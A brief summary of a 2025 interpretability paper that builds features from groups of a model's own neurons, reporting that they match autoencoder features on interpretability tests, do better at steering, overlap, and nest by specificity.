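*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses groups of neurons as its units. A group's writing vector is a weighted sum of the writing vectors of the model's own neurons, so a researcher can trace it back to particular weights. These groups did about as well as autoencoder features on interpretability tests and better on steering. The same neurons often belonged to several groups, and larger groups of concepts contained more specific ones. Some of the splitting seen in autoencoders may therefore reflect how the model combines its neurons.
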